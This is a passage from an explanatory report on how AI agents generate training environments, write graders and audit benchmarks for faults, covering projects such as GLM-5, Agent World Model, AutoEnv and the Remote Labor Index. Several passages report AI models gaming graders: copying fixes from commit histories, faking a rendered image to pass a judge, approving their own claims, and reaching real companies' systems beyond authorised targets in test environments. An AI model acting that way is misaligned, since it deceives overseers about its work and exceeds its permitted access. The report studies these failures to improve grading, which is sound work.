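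Better agents could make owners of records more willing to share them. Agents could remove names on the company's own computers before it shares anything, or use a small sample to show that a few thousand claims would be enough. But as agents get better at turning records into a capable model, the records become more valuable, and their owners may want more for them. It is hard to say which effect will be larger.

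The 2,400 examples that nearly matched Anthropic's own training don't show that developers will soon need less outside data for every skill. A model that gives in to a mistaken user can often answer correctly when the user doesn't push back, so an agent can use the model's own answers to teach it consistency. But a model that has never seen how German auditors treat a missing hotel invoice can't learn this by answering more questions. An agent can find the rule and write examples if it is in a public handbook, but if it exists only in the files of a few accounting firms, the developer needs one of them to agree to share it.

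## Building training environments

A developer that has receipts, policies and finished claims still needs a place for its model to practise. Agents can now write much of the software for this. They can turn existing code repositories into repair tasks, invent applications from scratch, or copy the websites and office programs that people already use. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorts published systems into much the same groups. It ranks existing tasks, such as those from repositories, as the most constrained starting point and invention as the freest, and notes that more freedom requires more checking.

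### Turning code repositories into tasks

A code repository stores a program and the history of its changes. Users report faults as *issues*, and programmers respond with *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that often include a new test. An issue and its fix provide nearly everything a training task needs. The issue becomes the instruction, the code before the fix becomes the starting point, and the tests become the grader.

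Suppose an open-source invoicing program assumes that every currency has cents, and a user complains that a ¥4,600 dinner shows up as ¥46.00. A programmer corrects the code and adds a test with a yen receipt. To turn this into a training task, an agent first gets the uncorrected version running in a clean container. It has to find out which versions of which other programs the code needs, and which command runs the tests. It then runs the tests on the old code, applies the programmer's fix and runs them again. The yen test has to fail before the fix and pass afterwards. The tests for euros and dollars have to pass both times, so that a model can't get a good score by fixing yen and breaking the other currencies. The finished task leaves out the programmer's fix, so the model has to write its own.

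*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes how the GLM-5 team built training environments from thousands of repositories. The team collected many issues and fixes from real projects, then used fixed rules and a language model to discard poor issue descriptions. An automated system based on the existing RepoLaunch framework worked out how to install each project and run its tests. Test results come in different formats, so a language model also wrote functions to read them and pick out the tests that changed from fail to pass. The team built more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages: Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby.

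Installation can fail because an old project needs a library version that nobody hosts any more. That failure is obvious, but a mismatch between the issue and the test is harder to spot. The programmer's yen test might call a function named "format_amount", which the issue never mentions, and a model that solved the problem with a function of another name would fail. Running the tests before and after the fix can't reveal this, because the programmer's own fix uses the expected name. The GLM-5 team added the necessary requirements to the task descriptions to keep them consistent with the tests.

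Environments can also break during training for reasons unrelated to the model. GLM-5's training program records why each attempt failed and discards those in which the environment crashed. If the environment crashes in three of eight attempts at the yen task, the program repeats some of the other five to fill the group. It drops the whole group if half or more crash. Scoring crashes as failures would teach the model to avoid whatever it happened to be doing when the environment crashed.

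Li and colleagues describe several ways to get more out of each repository. SWE-Gym, an early collection, drew on only 11 Python repositories. SWE-smith installs a repository once and shares that copy among thousands of tasks. DockSmith trains models to write and repair the files that set up a container. In CLI-Gym, agents deliberately break a working system, so the builders already have an example of it working.

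Some useful tasks have no matching issue. For work at a computer terminal, the GLM-5 team had a language model brainstorm new tasks from a set of real ones. An agent then wrote the instructions, container and tests for each draft. Another agent revised the results against criteria written by people, such as whether the tests matched the instructions and whether a model could exploit a shortcut. More than 90% of the containers built successfully, though a container can build even if nobody can solve the task inside it.

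In a variant of this process, an agent wrote each task from a web page about programming, ran a validation script on the task and revised it until it passed. A task may well pass even if the agent misread the page.

### Inventing whole applications

Office work such as accounting has no public history of issues and fixes to build environments from, so a developer may have a model invent an application for the agent to train in. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline from the University of North Carolina and the software company Snowflake. The pipeline produced 1,000 small applications for shopping, travel, finance and other everyday uses, with ten tasks each.

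The pipeline writes the tasks before it writes the software. GPT-5 first generates descriptions of possible applications from the names of 100 popular websites. A filter keeps applications that store and change records, removes near-duplicates and limits the most common categories. GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each remaining application. For an expense service, one task might be to file Dana's claim for a trip to Lyon.

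Next, GPT-5 designs a database with only the tables that the ten tasks need, such as employees, trips, receipts and claims, and fills it with invented records. It specifies the tools that the agent will use, such as one to create a claim and another to attach a receipt, and writes their code. Finally, it writes a program for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt. A language model reads this comparison and a record of the attempt, then decides the score. Wang and colleagues used a model for this because the generated software sometimes malfunctions in ways that a fixed check would count as the agent's mistakes.

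The average application has 18.5 database tables, 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code, but no graphical interface. Wang and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on clicking or logging in, so a model that trains on these applications learns to call tools but doesn't practice using a graphical interface, such as finding an upload button.

After GPT-5 writes the database, the records or the code, the pipeline runs the result. If it crashes, the pipeline sends the error message and the faulty code back to GPT-5, which can try up to five times. More than 85% of these parts ran on the first attempt, and they took about 1.1 tries on average. To save money, Wang and colleagues accepted an error rate of up to 10% at each stage. They put the total cost at $57.09 per 100 samples, over 40% of which went on specifying the tools.

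This loop mainly catches code that fails to run, so it can miss errors such as an expense service deducting sales tax twice. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of the applications. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. By the models' estimates, the bugs made 14% and 11.5% of tasks impossible. These figures weren't confirmed by people, and the models' counts of bugs per application differed considerably (4.1 and 2.7). People also looked at the bugs and traced 44% to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as a missing value, and 14% to operations that broke the database's rules.

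A model whose code runs more often doesn't necessarily write more correct code. With Sonnet 4.5 as the writer, 99% of the application code ran, compared with 87% for GPT-5. But the inspection found bugs in 89% of Sonnet's applications and 83% of GPT-5's, although Sonnet's had somewhat fewer bugs each.

Other systems start from different material or produce different kinds of software. According to Li and colleagues, LOGIGEN has an agent turn written rules into a database-backed environment, which would suit a developer that already has written expense policies. InfiniteWeb generates environments with a graphical interface, and Endless Terminals generates thousands of terminal tasks. The survey describes methods for checking correctness as well established, but research on variety, difficulty and similarity to real systems as preliminary.

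### Copying existing software

An invented expense service has whatever rules GPT-5 gave it. If the developer's customers all use the same product, the model should practise on that product's forms and menus, including the confusing ones.

An agent copying a web application might start with screenshots, help pages and, if the developer can get one, a trial account. It then builds pages that look like the original, a database, and the rules that connect the two. A tester carries out the same actions in both versions and compares the results. Engineers also need to be able to reset the copy to the same starting point before every attempt, which the original's maker probably had no reason to allow.

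Li and colleagues mention VeriEnv, in which a model clones real websites, and AutoWebWorld, which draws on sites such as Facebook and Gmail. Their survey lists tests of correctness for both, but tests of fidelity, or likeness to the real thing, only for VeriEnv. Fidelity matters because a clone can work flawlessly by its own rules and still teach a model habits that fail on the real site.

A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that hastily generated copies end up buggy and useless. For example, a page can look right in a screenshot even though its "submit" button displays a green tick and saves nothing. A model that practises there may learn to stop as soon as it sees the tick. A copy might also accept a claim for a trip two years ago, which the real product would reject as too late. Anyone who checks the database will notice the broken button, but they will find the missing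 deadline only if they think to try an old trip in both versions. One person's complaint isn't enough to tell how many copies are this bad.

Copying a game or physics simulator faithfully takes a lot of checking. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview rewrite four existing environments to run faster: Pong, a Game Boy emulator, a Pokémon battle simulator and HalfCheetah, a physics simulation of a running robot. The model also built a fifth environment from the published rules of a card game. Model fees ranged from five cents for Pong to about $6 for the battle simulator, though the $6 is extrapolated from five of its roughly 30 modules.

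The first tests checked single components, for example that an attack does the right amount of damage, and the next checked components working together. Then both versions ran 100 full episodes with the same random numbers and actions, and their output had to match at every step. Finally, Karten and colleagues trained models in the copy and tested them in the original, and vice versa. This can expose faults that the earlier tests miss, because a trained player gets into situations that random moves never produce.

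With only whole-episode tests, the agent failed to reproduce HalfCheetah in 42 rounds of revision. The tests showed that the robot's movement was wrong but not which part of the physics was responsible, and the agent kept rewriting code that wasn't the cause. One of the faults was a force with the wrong sign. With component tests as well, the agent finished in five rounds. For Pong, whole-episode tests were enough. Component tests caught 68% of the bugs in the battle simulator, partly because they ran first. Tests also revealed that an early version of the card game used another game's rules.

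The copies were made for speed, because running the environment can take 50 to 90% of the time in this kind of training. The battle simulator went from 681 steps a second during training to about 15 million, mostly because the original was a server for human players and the copy runs thousands of battles at once on a graphics processor. The copy of HalfCheetah only matched the speed of Google's hand-tuned version.

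Karten and colleagues conclude that all five environments are equivalent to their originals, but this is doubtful for HalfCheetah. Models trained in the copy averaged 1,026 in the copy and 1,133 in the original. The difference of 107 exceeds the margin of 100 that the researchers had set for equivalence.

Copies of office software are harder to check this way. Karten and colleagues had the original code and could run the original and the copy side by side as often as they liked. A developer copying another company's expense product sees only the screens, and may have a single trial account that it can't reset. The developer could ask the product's maker for a test version, which is a good reason to seek a partnership.

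### What a usable environment costs

The cost of each usable environment depends on how many of the generated ones are useless. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports how many pass each stage of checking. Its system generates small game-like worlds, such as a maze of rooms with coloured doors. Each has about 470 lines of code and six possible actions. The system expands a theme into a detailed description and a specification, and Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code from these, with up to 40 rounds of repair.

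A simple agent then plays each world briefly, and 90% of the worlds run without crashing. Next, the system generates levels and checks basic properties, such as whether the player can reach the goal. Of the remaining worlds, 96.7% pass. Finally, a weaker and a stronger model both play. If the weaker one consistently scores higher, Zhang and colleagues discard the world, because its scores probably depend on luck. 74.7% pass this last check, so the overall yield is

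0.90 × 0.967 × 0.747 ≈ 0.65

or 65 of the 100 themes they tried.

People had reviewed and edited 25 of these themes, and 80% of those led to a world that passed everything, compared with 60% of the 75 that came straight from a language model. The original theme for a dream maze had rooms with "weird physics like anti gravity". The edited version specified that the red and blue doors swap destinations in anti-gravity rooms, which a programmer can implement. The groups were small and had different themes, so the 20-point difference only suggests that editing helps.

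Zhang and colleagues give an average cost of $4.12 per environment, which appears to be the cost per attempt. The average was $4.33 for the raw themes and $3.48 for the edited ones. Weighting these by the number of themes attempted (75 and 25) gives $4.12, while weighting them by the number that passed (45 and 20) gives $4.07. A developer would therefore need to add the cost of failed attempts to estimate the cost of each environment that passes. The figure almost certainly leaves out people's time, since the themes that people edited were cheaper.

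A developer would also want somebody to look at each world before training a model on it. If every world that passes the automatic checks turns out to be good, then

cost per usable environment = generation cost ÷ yield + cost of human review

At $4 per attempt and a 65% yield, generation costs about $6.15 per usable result. Adding an assumed $50 for review brings the total to about $56. At $150 an hour, the rate assumed for a researcher in Anthropic's study, $50 pays for 20 minutes of review.

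Review accounts for most of the cost. Free generation would save the developer about $6 per environment, while halving the review time would save $25. Automatic checks save money mainly by keeping bad environments away from the reviewer. Without them, the reviewer would have to review all 100 environments to find the 65 good ones, and the cost of each good one would rise to ($4 + $50) ÷ 0.65, or about $83. With the checks in place, if the reviewer rejects a quarter of the environments that pass them, each good one costs about $75.

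Twenty minutes of checking might be enough for a small maze, but not for an application with 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools. A developer that builds one copy of an office product can use it for hundreds of tasks, so it is reasonable to spend several days checking the copy, though the tasks still need their own review.

Worlds that pass every automatic check may still differ from what their designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues asked the generator for some misleading worlds, in which poison might restore health and water reduce it. To their surprise, models scored higher on these than on ordinary worlds. When they reversed only the wording of ordinary worlds, scores dropped by 68.8%. Misleading wording does make a world harder, so the generator had probably made the misleading worlds simpler in other ways, which the three checks would not have caught.

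### What a training gain shows

Wang and colleagues tested their invented applications by training Qwen3 models of three sizes on 526 of the 1,000, with up to 1,024 copies of the applications running at once. The table shows the results for the middle size, which has 8 billion parameters (weights). BFCL is the test of calls to software tools that PostTrainBench also uses. In τ²-bench, a model serves customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and in MCP-Universe it uses real online services such as maps and financial data. EnvScaler also generates applications, but starts from existing sets of tasks. The share of impossible tasks comes from the two models that inspected samples of the software.

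| Training | Impossible tasks | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Agent World Model's tasks, with GPT-5 simulating the software | – | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler's applications | 47–57% | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model's applications | 12–14% | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Training on Agent World Model raised the overall scores of all three model sizes on all three tests. Most of its applications had bugs, so this is good evidence that a generated collection can be useful even when parts of it are incorrect. The gain does not show that any particular application works.

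EnvScaler's results are stronger evidence for the same point. The inspecting models classified about half of its tasks as impossible, yet the model trained on them got the best τ²-bench score in the table. On BFCL, the same model scored 17 points lower than it had before training. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench. If so, a set of environments can produce a good test score because it resembles the test, even when much of the set is broken.

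The training method partly explains why broken tasks do limited harm. If every attempt at a task fails with the same score, the model learns nothing from it and the developer only wastes some computing power. The harm is greater when attempts at a broken task get different scores. Agent World Model gives a score of 0.1 for partial completion, so if a bug makes it impossible to submit a claim, training could still reinforce whichever attempt looked closest to finished. Only about 4% of attempts during training ended in an error in the environment itself.

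Variety also seems to matter. A small model got much worse when trained on only 10 applications, probably because it adapted too closely to them. It improved substantially with 100 and further with 526. A developer on a fixed budget might therefore do better with several hundred imperfect applications than with ten perfect ones, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that trade-off.

The gains are also narrower than they appear from the overall scores. On BFCL, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 14 to 21 points in the two categories that mostly require single calls, but by only one point on tasks with several turns, which the applications were supposed to teach. Part of the improvement may come from learning to write calls in the right format, but not all of it can, because training on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the software produced no gain on BFCL at this size.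 The trained model also did worse (70.8 compared with 76.4) on questions that test whether it holds back when no suitable tool exists. The applications contained no such cases, and the scoring always encouraged the use of tools.

None of the comparisons included training environments built by experts. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same number of tasks with the same amount of computing, one on generated applications and the other on applications built by accountants and engineers, then compare them on real expense claims. Without such a test, a developer can reasonably conclude that generated environments are worth adding to its training, but not that they can replace the ones it buys or builds by hand.

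Developers should be stricter about a generated environment if they want to use it to test a finished model, because every impossible task lowers the model's score regardless of its ability. Training can still work with some impossible tasks, as long as the model can learn from the rest.

### Who designs the procedure

Agents wrote nearly all the code in these projects, but people designed the procedure for writing it. Wang and colleagues decided that the tasks should come before the database and that a model should determine the final scores. The GLM-5 team wrote the criteria for revising terminal tasks. Zhang and colleagues had the idea of comparing a weak player with a strong one. Karten and colleagues wrote the prompts and designed the structure of the tests. That structure mattered in the HalfCheetah experiment, where the same agent failed under one test design and succeeded under another.

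In such a pipeline, a model writes one well-defined part at a time and gets prompt feedback when the part doesn't run. An agent with an open-ended assignment has to divide the work and test each part itself, which may partly explain why OpenAI's reported success rate for building environments is much lower than the rates for the pipeline's individual stages. Running a finished pipeline could count as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, since an engineer can ask for 500 applications and inspect the results. However, a high yield from the pipeline is not evidence that an agent could have designed it.

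The difference matters when a developer wants a new kind of environment. Suppose it also wants its expense model to phone hotels about missing invoices. Agent World Model can produce another thousand databases with tools, but it can't produce this environment until someone works out how software should imitate a hotel receptionist and what counts as a successful call.

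## Writing graders and checking tasks for faults

Someone has to decide what counts as success before anyone can write a grader for a phone call to a hotel or an expense claim. Turning that decision into a program is often quick. An agent could write the grader for Dana's trip to Lyon in a few minutes. Checking whether the grader is right takes longer, because a faulty grader runs without errors just as a correct one does, and training uses whatever scores it produces.

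### Five checks

A team can check five things about each task before using it. In the table, "reference solution" means the answer that the task's writer supplies.

| Check | What an agent can do alone | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The task can be solved | Run the reference solution, and have a second agent try the task from the instruction alone | Attempt the task if every agent fails |
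| The grader accepts correct answers | Write several different correct solutions and submit them | Decide whether an unusual solution is correct |
| The grader rejects wrong answers | Submit empty, half-finished and dishonest answers | Read some of the accepted attempts |
| The task is neither too easy nor too hard | Run the model many times and count the passes | Very little, if the grader is sound |
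| The environment is closed off from real systems | Search for stored passwords and list the outside addresses within reach | Set the limits from outside and confirm that they hold |

Agents do best at checks with a definite result, such as counting passes. Deciding what is correct is harder. Suppose a model enters the Lyon dinner on an expense claim as two lines, €30 for food and €4 for mineral water. The total is right, but the grader rejects the claim because it has five lines and the grader accepts only four. Someone who knows the company's policy has to decide whether the model or the grader is wrong.

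Wrong answers can be hard to anticipate, too. A model might file the correct claim and then log in as Dana's manager to approve it. A grader that checks only the claim would give the model full marks, and an agent that invents dishonest answers to test the grader may not produce this one.

Checking the environment also protects people outside the company. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let models reach real companies' systems, in some cases during tests run by an outside partner. An environment with an open network is especially risky when the task is impossible, because a model that can't succeed inside the environment may try something outside it. After one incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how models behave when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised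 target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures come from OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. Astra's good result on this one test doesn't justify leaving a network open.

### How hard a task should be

Under GRPO, a group of attempts teaches the model nothing if they all get the same score. Say the model passes a task with probability p, and the training program runs a group of G separate attempts. All of them pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

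chance that a group contains both passes and failures = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 64 attempts and a pass rate of 2%, all 64 fail about 27% of the time and almost never all pass, so the chance of a useful group is 73%. With a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance drops to about 6%, and the developer would need about 16 groups, or more than 1,000 attempts, to get one that teaches the model anything. Smaller groups are less likely to be useful. With eight attempts, as in the Lyon example, the chance at a 2% pass rate is only 15%.

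These numbers fit what people in the industry ask for. Several told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a task's true pass rate is one in 128, the loosest of these standards, a group of 64 attempts would be useful about 39% of the time.

Requiring at least one success is also a noisy way to filter tasks. A team that drops every task with no success in 64 attempts will throw away 27% of the tasks whose true pass rate is 2%. So a task with no passes may be broken or just difficult. One founder's answer was a blind solve, in which another person does the task without seeing the reference solution. If that person succeeds, the task is worth keeping, because a task the model always fails now can become useful after more training. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%.

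At the other end, a developer might discard a task once the model passes about 70% of the time, probably because the model has less left to learn from it and the computing power would do more good on a harder task. The formula doesn't explain this threshold, since nearly every group of 64 still contains both passes and failures at a 70% pass rate, and about 96% of groups do at a 95% pass rate.

An agent can do all of this measuring by itself. It has to repeat the measurements as the model improves, because a pass rate describes one model at one stage of its training. The pass rate is also only as reliable as the grader that produces it.

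### What a small error in the grader does

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at some hard tasks and 5% of them, or 50, are truly correct. The grader accepts all 50, but it also accepts 2% of the 950 wrong attempts, which is 19. The model gets a reward for 69 attempts, and

share of rewarded attempts that are wrong = 19 ÷ (50 + 19) ≈ 28%

The grader rejected 98% of the wrong attempts, but more than a quarter of the rewards still went to bad work. The same grader would work well on an easier task. If half the attempts were correct, only about 2% of the rewarded ones would be wrong, compared with about two thirds if 1% were correct. Developers want tasks that the model seldom solves, so they need graders with very low error rates.

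In the extreme case, the task is impossible and the model never solves it. If the grader accepts 2% of wrong attempts, the measured pass rate will still be 2%, which is about what Barber and Denain's interviewees ask for. The task would pass the difficulty check, and training on it would reward only wrong answers.

GRPO also gives rare passes the most weight. If one attempt in a group of 64 passes, its advantage is about +7.9, compared with −0.13 for each failure. The correct Lyon claims, two in a group of eight, each got +1.7. If the grader passed the one attempt by mistake, training reinforces it more than it would reinforce a correct answer to an easier task.

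Unrelated grading mistakes may do limited harm because they don't all push the model the same way. Reward hacking is worse because the wrong attempts that pass often share a trick. Training makes the trick more common, so more wrong attempts pass and the 2% grows. Scores rise too, so the model appears to be learning well.

A researcher at a neolab gave Barber and Denain two examples from coding. The model may search for a published solution, or it may look through the repository's later *commits* (saved versions of the code) and find the programmer's fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the well-known test SWE-bench Pro after it found that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A better grader wouldn't have helped much, because a copied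 fix is correct and passes every test. The remedy is to remove the later commits from the environment.

Another neolab researcher said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Graders rarely meet this standard on the first try, and one founder said that checking them for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Barber and Denain report that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, but that it was still their interviewees' main concern.

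Graders that reject correct answers cause a different problem. If the grader in the example accepted only half of the 50 correct attempts, the share of rewards that went to wrong attempts would rise from 28% to 43%. The model would also learn whatever distinguishes the accepted half, such as a phrasing that the grader happens to check for.

Bad tasks are expensive even when they do no lasting damage. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that developers spend around $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

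A grader can also measure the wrong thing accurately. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding test hosted by the data company Snorkel, has a basic solve rate that excludes design and a stricter one that includes a "taste judge" and design preferences. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) reports results for four models. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but the lowest stricter rate, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a basic rate of 46.5% and the highest stricter rate, 29.1%. A developer that trained on the basic score would reinforce habits that the stricter score penalises. The two rates alone don't show whether the taste judge's ratings match experienced engineers' preferences.

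### Faults in carefully made test sets

Companies seldom publish the fault rates of their training tasks, so we have to estimate them from public test sets. These probably have fewer faults than most training tasks, because their makers knew that rivals would study the results. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI reviewed three of the best-known test sets.

| Test set | What the reviewers examined closely | Faulty items | Share of the whole set |
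|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 coding problems) | 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 public coding tasks) | 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged | 200 according to agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath (350 mathematics problems) | The full set | 147 | 42% |

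In 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older collection and keeping 500 that were supposed to have fair tests and complete descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that a new audit of 138 of these problems found faults in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers examined each problem in the audit, and another team verified any issue they raised.

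The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details the description never mentions, like the yen test that calls a function by name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality that the description doesn't ask for. For example, one problem came from a fix for three separate issues in a mathematics library. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

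For its audit, OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. Such a sample tends to include tests that reject good solutions, because they produce failures, but mostly misses tests that accept bad solutions, because they produce passes. The 16% is therefore a minimum, and it provides very little information about lenient tests, which are the more dangerous kind for training.

Some models also passed tasks that should have been close to impossible, including 31 that GPT-5.2 solved. In one of those 31, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Solving a task therefore doesn't prove that the instruction contains enough information, because the agent may have seen the answer before.

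OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and copied or remembered solutions may explain some of the rest.

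Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected edition of June 2026 fixed 135 problems and removed 12. The hardest tier had errors in 19 of its 50 problems, which made it about as faulty as the others. This is the only one of the three figures that covers every item, so it is the best guide to how often experts make mistakes in difficult tasks. But it is about mathematics, where a wrong reference answer is the obvious danger, and a set of expense tasks would have different faults.

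### How well agents find the faults

Agents helped with the SWE-bench Pro audit, and OpenAI compared their work with that of engineers. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a vague instruction from one that a programmer could work out from the rest of the project. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken.

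The engineers confirmed 87% of the filter's flags. Even among the 37 flagged tasks they didn't confirm, "not broken" was never the most common label, so the filter raised few false alarms. The agents and the researcher were more cautious than the engineers and marked about a fifth fewer tasks as broken. When the agents' process assigned a type of fault, the engineers' labels overlapped with it 74% of the time. The biggest disagreement was over tests that check too little, which make reward hacking easier. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' process in 4.1%.

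The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag weren't reviewed in the same depth, so the audit can't show how many faults it missed. Some of those tasks may well have lenient tests.

A smaller audit, described in Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, had similar results. It covered a test set whose makers had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had also used an agent to look for ways to cheat. Gabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It rated 15 tasks 3 or lower. Gabor checked these by hand and found real problems in 13, so 87% of the flags were right here too. Gabor thought the tasks with higher ratings were generally fine, but that is one person's judgement, not a measured detection rate.

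In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. After human review, the corrected edition addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Subtracting the first figure from the second doesn't give the AI's misses, because the later count may include errors that weren't fatal. But the AI review found many faults in problems that experts had already vetted.

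Studies of other material may help show where such checkers work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. It covers only errors with a clear right or wrong answer, such as a bad calculation or a table that contradicts the text, and excludes questions of significance and clarity. Experts checked 316 of the mistakes it identified. For an expense task, the equivalent would be to have the agent look for a wrong total or a missing receipt, and let an accountant decide whether the situation is realistic.

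A developer can plant faults in tasks to measure directly how well an agent finds them. It could take 200 tasks that accountants have checked thoroughly and break 50 of them in known ways, for example by changing an amount in a reference solution or deleting a check from a grader. If the agent flags 40 of the 50 and 15 of the other 150, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but the developer would learn what the agent overlooks. The planted faults should include plenty of lenient graders, given the engineers' disagreement with OpenAI's agents.

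### AI judges and the Remote Labor Index

Auditors can check coding tasks by running the tests, but an advertisement or a floor plan has no tests to run. A good measurement of how well AI judges do this kind of work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. It measures how often an agent can complete a paid freelance project from start to finish. None of the projects consists of writing training tasks, so the scoring is more relevant here than the projects themselves.

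The developers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the Upwork platform and kept 240. The remaining projects cover 23 of the platform's 64 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The developers left out work that requires talking to the client. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and cost $143,991 in total, with a median price of $200.

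Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses people for all its scoring. Three evaluators each compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The majority decides, and the paper reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

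At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and its accepted work was worth $1,720. Scale AI sorted the failures into overlapping groups. In 45.6% of failed projects the work was below a professional standard, in 35.7% it was incomplete, and in 17.6% files were corrupt or unusable. In another group, 14.8% of failed projects, the parts didn't match. For example, an agent submitted two different rings for one design.

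The latest rate is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. An earlier figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, because evaluators had scored only 218 projects before the American government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The newer agents had better conditions than those tested at the launch, including up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 at the launch.

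Scoring by hand is slow and expensive, so the organisers built an AI judge, an agent that was supposed to open both pieces of work in the proper software, inspect them and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. They set its threshold so that its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. Then they applied it to two newer models that it hadn't judged before. The first two columns of figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column is calculated from them, generously assuming that the judge accepted every project that people accepted.

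| Model | People accepted | AI judge accepted | Minimum share of the judge's acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. Other reasonable thresholds gave factors of roughly 3 and 2.5. The judge must have accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad projects, which is six times the error rate in the worked example. At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted must have been bad.

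The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the judge's poor command of professional software, a weakness it shared with the agents whose work it was judging. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. It made a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. Anyone who opens the 3D model and looks at its geometry can see the fraud, but the judge couldn't reliably do that.

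The new models' working method may also have contributed. Each model worked with a critic, a second agent that reviewed the result as a demanding client would, and revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The organisers found that this improved the work, but it may have removed only the faults that an AI judge detects.

Despite its errors, the judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help a developer see whether a new model is better than the last. Training needs a more exact judge, one that can tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A judge can rank models correctly on average over many projects and still often be wrong about individual attempts.

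In the index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, and finished some long coding jobs in minutes. A developer therefore can't assume that a task is hard for its model because it takes a person a long time. To set difficulty, the developer has to run the model on the task and count how often it succeeds.

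### When the same kind of model builds, solves and grades

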